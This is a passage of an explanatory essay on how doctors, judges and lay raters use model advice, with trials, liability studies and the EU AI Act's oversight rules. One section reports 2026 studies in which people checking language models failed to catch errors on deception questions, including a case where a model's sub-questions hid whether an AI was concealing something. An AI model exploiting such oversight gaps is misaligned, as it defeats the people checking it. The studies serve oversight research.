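| Always | Model | Model | Model | 77% |
| Never | No model | No model | No model | 75% |
| Start late | No model | No model | Model | 80% |
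| Stop early | Model | Model | No model | 71% |

Comparing these groups in the third month gives four effects:

- The *global effect* is always having the model compared with never having it: 77 − 75 = +2 points.
- The *immediate effect* is using it for the first time compared with never having it: 80 − 75 = +5 points.
- The *habituation effect* is using it after long exposure compared with using it for the first time: 77 − 80 = −3 points.
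- The *skilling effect* is losing it after long exposure compared with never having it: 71 − 75 = −4 points.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A hospital that measured only the global effect would see a small benefit and might conclude that the model wasn't much use. The other figures show that it helped a lot at first but that the doctors then began to use it badly, which better training or fewer alerts might correct. They also show that the doctors would do worse than before if the system went down.

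Many trials instead randomise each case, so the same doctor has the model for some patients and not for others. Suppose this exposure is enough to change the invented doctors' habits completely. They will be right about 77% of patients with the model and 71% without it. The benefit will appear to be six points when it is really two, because the doctors are now less accurate without the model than they would have been if the hospital had never bought it.

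Wang and Baiocchi's design splits the doctors into more than two groups, which makes each comparison less precise. A hospital that only wants to measure the global effect can do better with two groups, one that always has the model and one that never does. The design also assumes that the model stays the same throughout and that doctors don't influence one another, which may be hard to ensure in a busy department.

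The Dane County trial randomised cases and had only one judge, so it could not compare separate groups of judges. Its analysis assumes that seeing the PSA in one case didn't affect the judge's decisions in others. If the judge had picked up the PSA's way of weighing criminal records and applied it to every case, decisions in the two halves of the trial would look alike even if the score had changed the judge's work. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of the trial found no sign of this carry-over, but may have had too few cases to detect it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that the influence of Virginia's sentencing risk tool on judges declined over time.

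### People checking stronger AI systems

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems far weaker than today's. Two studies from 2026 tested whether people can add anything to recent language models on tasks that resemble checking an AI's work.

Xu and colleagues published a study in May covering 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was 19 percentage points more accurate than majority votes of people recruited online. The researchers then built rules that used the AI's answer unless its confidence was low or the people's confidence was higher. The best rule was right on 69.3% of questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

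That difference could easily be due to luck, and with 952 questions the study had almost no chance of confirming it. If the combination and the AI differ on 3% of questions, with one right and the other wrong, a test needs about 15,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points. Even if the gain were real, it would hardly justify the cost of the human answers.

The rules failed partly because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

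The researchers also tried helping people on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest real benefit where the AI was wrong, but most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers.

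In another version, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people worked with it on those where its confidence was low. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the model produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people had no opportunity to notice.

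On these low-confidence questions, choosing between the AI's answer and an individual person's answer according to their confidence did better than either alone, whether or not the person had help. The advantage was not significant when the researchers used people's majority votes instead of individual answers.

In a study published in October, Shi and colleagues found that people and the AI were much more evenly matched on 3,957 safety-related questions. The oracle ceiling was 78.0%, while Sonnet alone scored 65.3%. People were also better partners for an AI than another AI was, because the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

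Neither helping people nor choosing between the answers reliably captured this potential gain. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, but they were right about different questions:

| | Unaided committees | Committees that saw Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 37% | 21% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

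The help makes people less useful for checking an AI. They gain correct answers on questions Sonnet already got right, but lose some on questions where only people could have corrected it. With fewer corrections available, the oracle ceiling falls from 78% to about 72%. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so someone who looked only at that would miss the loss.

Showing people several candidates rarely helped them notice when the AI's first choice was wrong, although it was meant to. On questions about lying AI systems, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from three. People didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. They seem to have found the wrong answer convincing for the same reasons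 Sonnet ranked it first.

Other results varied widely. Both kinds of help the researchers tried raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but showing candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions. Part of that drop was due to a weaker assistant, because the AI that produced the candidates could not search the web, while the Sonnet whose accuracy the study reports could. All these comparisons are observational.

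The researchers then tested automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, using 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. They picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which makes the rules look better than they are. Even so, the average was 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Some combinations gained, but no rule worked consistently. The researchers could read the internal workings of a smaller model, but measures taken from them were no more dependable.

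Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the AI's verdict. They cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people were better at judging when to rely on the AI if they saw search results instead of its conclusion. The evidence would give people something to check the answer against, and might preserve more of their own corrections.

### What lay raters can show about experts

Participants in both 2026 studies were recruited online, and most had no special knowledge of the questions. The results are directly relevant to companies that hire such people to rate AI systems, but they are much weaker evidence of what a cardiologist or a security engineer would add.

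The size of the possible gain is the hardest result to carry over from lay raters to experts. On a set of graduate-level science questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the lay raters' majority votes were right 44% of the time and GPT-5-mini was right 68% of the time. A physicist would do far better than the lay raters on the physics questions and might correct many of the AI's mistakes, but she might correct few if she and the AI find the same questions hard. We can't tell which from the lay raters' answers, and Xu and colleagues say that the results could be very different with experts.

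Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%, because people can't add much where the AI is nearly always right. The 12.7% of questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong is therefore not an estimate of how often a person could correct an AI in ordinary work. A stronger model would also make some of those mistakes less often.

How people respond to advice may carry over better, but not completely. The lay raters abandoned many of their own correct answers after seeing the AI's, but the radiologists who worked with CheXpert gave its predictions too little weight. A display that stops lay raters from copying could therefore make radiologists even more reluctant to change their minds. Across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but whether people or the AI were better at the task made a large difference.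 This suggests checking whether the experts are better than the model at the task in question, instead of relying on their job title.

Lay raters are still useful for finding faults in a method before experts spend time on it. If a program breaks a question about deception into questions about gardening, an expert won't be able to answer the original question from the pieces either. A hospital could use a cheap trial with lay raters to discard designs that hide the relevant information. Its own doctors would then need to judge a sample of real cases without the model, followed by different cases with it. The hospital would need to compare both results with the model's own.

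## Answering for an override

An experiment can show whether doctors or judges do better with a model, but they also have to think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. A patient may sue, or a released defendant may commit a crime that makes the news. If overriding a model brings more blame than following it, some people will follow advice they believe is wrong.

### How mock jurors judge an ignored warning

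In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues used simulated malpractice cases to test how people assign blame. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. In each case, the radiologist's mistake stayed the same while the AI's role varied.

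*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was there. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI found could also be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

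Some of this difference is reasonable. If the AI missed the bleed too, it was probably hard to see, and a radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look again. But a jury never hears about the warnings that radiologists were right to dismiss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags nine of those and 50 of the others. A radiologist dismisses 51 of the 59 flags and is right about 50 of them. Only the override she got wrong can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed.

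Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Which rate a court hears matters. In the invented example, the AI classifies 95% of all scans correctly, but 85% of its flags are false alarms. A juror who hears only the 95% figure may think the radiologist was reckless to ignore a flag.

Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering follow-up tests they consider unnecessary. If the invented radiologist accepted every flag, she would find one more bleed and order 50 more needless tests. That may be worthwhile for brain bleeds, but it could easily not be for a less dangerous condition.

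### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

A second experiment, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), tested whether doctors are legally safer following an AI that departs from normal practice. Participants considered the case of a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American participants answered as jurors. The study also included German lay people for comparison, and German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

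All three groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When the advice was nonstandard, they rated accepting and rejecting it as about equally reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had used the same four scenarios with 2,000 American adults, and the newer study reproduced its main result.

However, a doctor who rejects standard advice is also giving an unusual dose, so that comparison mixes two reasons for blame. Sorting the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates them:

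| Dose given | AI's recommendation | American lay people | German doctors | German lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

For the same dose, the rating was higher in all six comparisons when the AI had recommended it, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Giving the dose the AI recommended therefore seems to offer doctors some protection, whether or not they follow normal practice.

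The size of that protection in a real court is unknown. The largest gap in these comparisons is about three-quarters of a point, and every average is above the middle of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. In a real trial, lawyers and opposing experts would argue about whether the doctor should have trusted the AI, with few precedents to guide them.

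### A recommendation without a new prediction

Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions after receiving recommendations that contained no new information about defendants. Before June 2011, they could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. A new policy then kept the same risk calculation but added a recommendation not to set money bail (the money defendants must pay to leave jail) for defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate.

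*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which received no such recommendation, before and after the change. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have come from the policy's other requirement, that judges consider the predictions, which some had probably ignored before.

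To separate the two effects, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. The risk label changes at that line but the recommendation doesn't, so a jump in judges' decisions there shows that they were using the label. By comparing the jump before and after the policy, Albright inferred that judges had already been using risk labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other roughly 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had previously spared 30 of 100 such defendants from money bail, they would now spare about 39 to 42.

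Albright also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no record of convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see without an algorithm that they were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's knowledge of the risk. The reason is less clear. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if the defendant commits a crime. The results fit that explanation, but judges might also have taken the recommendation as a statement of how much risk the state wanted them to accept. Albright is less specific in the summary on the Minneapolis Fed's website, referring only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

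### How blame moves the threshold

The threshold formula for acting on a prediction shows how sharing the blame could have this effect. Suppose a judge counts unnecessary money bail as a cost of 1 and misconduct by a released defendant as a cost of 3. Money bail is then worthwhile above a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Now add the cost of public blame to the judge, using invented numbers:

| Recommendation | Cost of misconduct, including blame | Judge sets money bail above a risk of |
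|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 = 5 | 17% |
| No money bail | 3 + 0 = 3 | 25% |
| Money bail | 3 + 5 = 8 | 11% |

A judge requires money bail from a defendant with a 20% risk if there is no recommendation, but not if the recommendation is lenient, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same. Blame lowers the level of risk at which a judge requires money bail because it is one-sided. The public can see a crime committed by someone the judge released, but nobody can see that a jailed person would have behaved well if released (the selective labels problem).

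Elections change how much blame matters to judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little throughout.

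Judges may have followed the recommendations to protect themselves from blame, or they may have wanted to look tough and would have detained more people regardless. Either way, there was no reason for defendants' risk to change with the electoral calendar. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively. A hospital or court therefore can't rely on the threat of blame to make people use a model well.

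### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products.

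Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is relying too much on a model's advice, but not the opposite mistake of relying on it too little. The radiologists who worked with CheXpert gave its predictions too little weight, and a warning about automation bias could have made them trust it even less. A doctor who is aware of a bias also still doesn't know which predictions are wrong. A hospital could comply by giving its doctors a training course and an override button, and still not know whether their overrides help patients.

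### Who pays when the advice is wrong

In the United States, the argument is mainly about who should pay for an injury. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

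The AMA's main argument is that doctors have limited control over clinical AI. A doctor may receive a plausible recommendation based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, with no way to check what the AI used. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA had already argued that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control.

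In an Alabama case over a death involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

Protecting doctors could also increase the pressure to follow AI. A law limited to injuries caused by AI products could protect a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation, because she could say that the product caused the injury, but it would leave a doctor who overrides a correct recommendation exposed. To avoid favouring either choice, a law would have to protect reasonable overrides as well. It would also need to keep some penalty for carelessness, or doctors would have less reason to check the advice.

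### Should a person have the last word?

Rules that give a person the final decision are hard to defend on accuracy alone. For yes-or-no questions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter complained that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

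Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't assume that they will be right when they do. There are also reasons other than average accuracy to involve a person. A defendant can tell a judge that a conviction on the record belongs to someone else, and the judge can look into it and change the decision. A judge can also be required to give reasons, and can lose the job for giving bad ones. Punishing a model would be meaningless, and so would an apology from it to the defendant.

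These reasons justify having someone who answers for decisions and can reverse them, but they don't show that this person must decide every case first. A hospital could let a model clear the scans on which it is reliably better, name a doctor responsible for that rule, and give patients a way to ask for a human reading. An appeal works only if people know that a model made the decision and can get a prompt reply, which is a serious difficulty for someone in jail. Appeals also work badly for errors patients can't notice, such as a missed tumour, so the hospital would still have to check a random sample of cleared scans.

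Accountability also requires some control over the decision. A radiologist who has ten seconds for each scan and can't see what information the model used has little control, so naming her as the final decision-maker mostly determines who gets sued over a mistake.

### What to record

A hospital can't learn from overrides, or defend a reasonable one, unless it records them properly. Each record needs:

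- **Both judgements.** The doctor's own estimate and the model's prediction should be probabilities where possible, along with the model's version and the final decision.
- **Their order.** The record should show whether the doctor gave her estimate before or after she saw the prediction.
- **The reason.** She should enter it at the time, before anyone knows the outcome, and name a fact that someone else could check.
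- **The later outcome.** The record should also say how the hospital learned it, and leave it marked as unknown if nobody did.

The hospital needs the same information for cases where the doctor and the model agreed. Otherwise it can't tell how often a supposed warning sign appears when nothing is wrong.

When doctors give specific reasons for overriding a model, the hospital can test what they know. Suppose they override it 60 times because a patient takes blood thinners and are right 45 times, but override it 80 times on "clinical impression" and are right 30 times. The hospital should add blood thinners to the model's inputs and look more closely at the overrides based on clinical impression. A reason alone proves little, since the researchers in Harris County found one for every unusual ruling they examined.

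The same records can do harm if managers use them to rank doctors. Suppose 20 equally good doctors each make 20 overrides a year, and each override has a 60% chance of being right. On average, two or three of the doctors will be right in fewer than half of their overrides by luck alone. A doctor who treats unusual patients may also have good reason to override more often than her colleagues.

Lawyers can use the records selectively too. A patient's lawyer will want the one override that went wrong, and a developer's lawyer will want proof that the doctor had the final say. Doctors who expect this may write reasons to protect themselves, or follow the model to avoid creating a record. Asking for a reason only when they override the model makes following it even easier, so a hospital could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree with it. The hospital could keep the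 records it uses for learning separate from disciplinary files, although a court might still order it to release them.

Developers may want to retrain a model on the overrides, treating each one as a correction. If doctors have been wrongly dismissing a type of warning, the new model will learn to stop giving it. The doctors and the model will then disagree less often, so the model will seem from the records to have improved.
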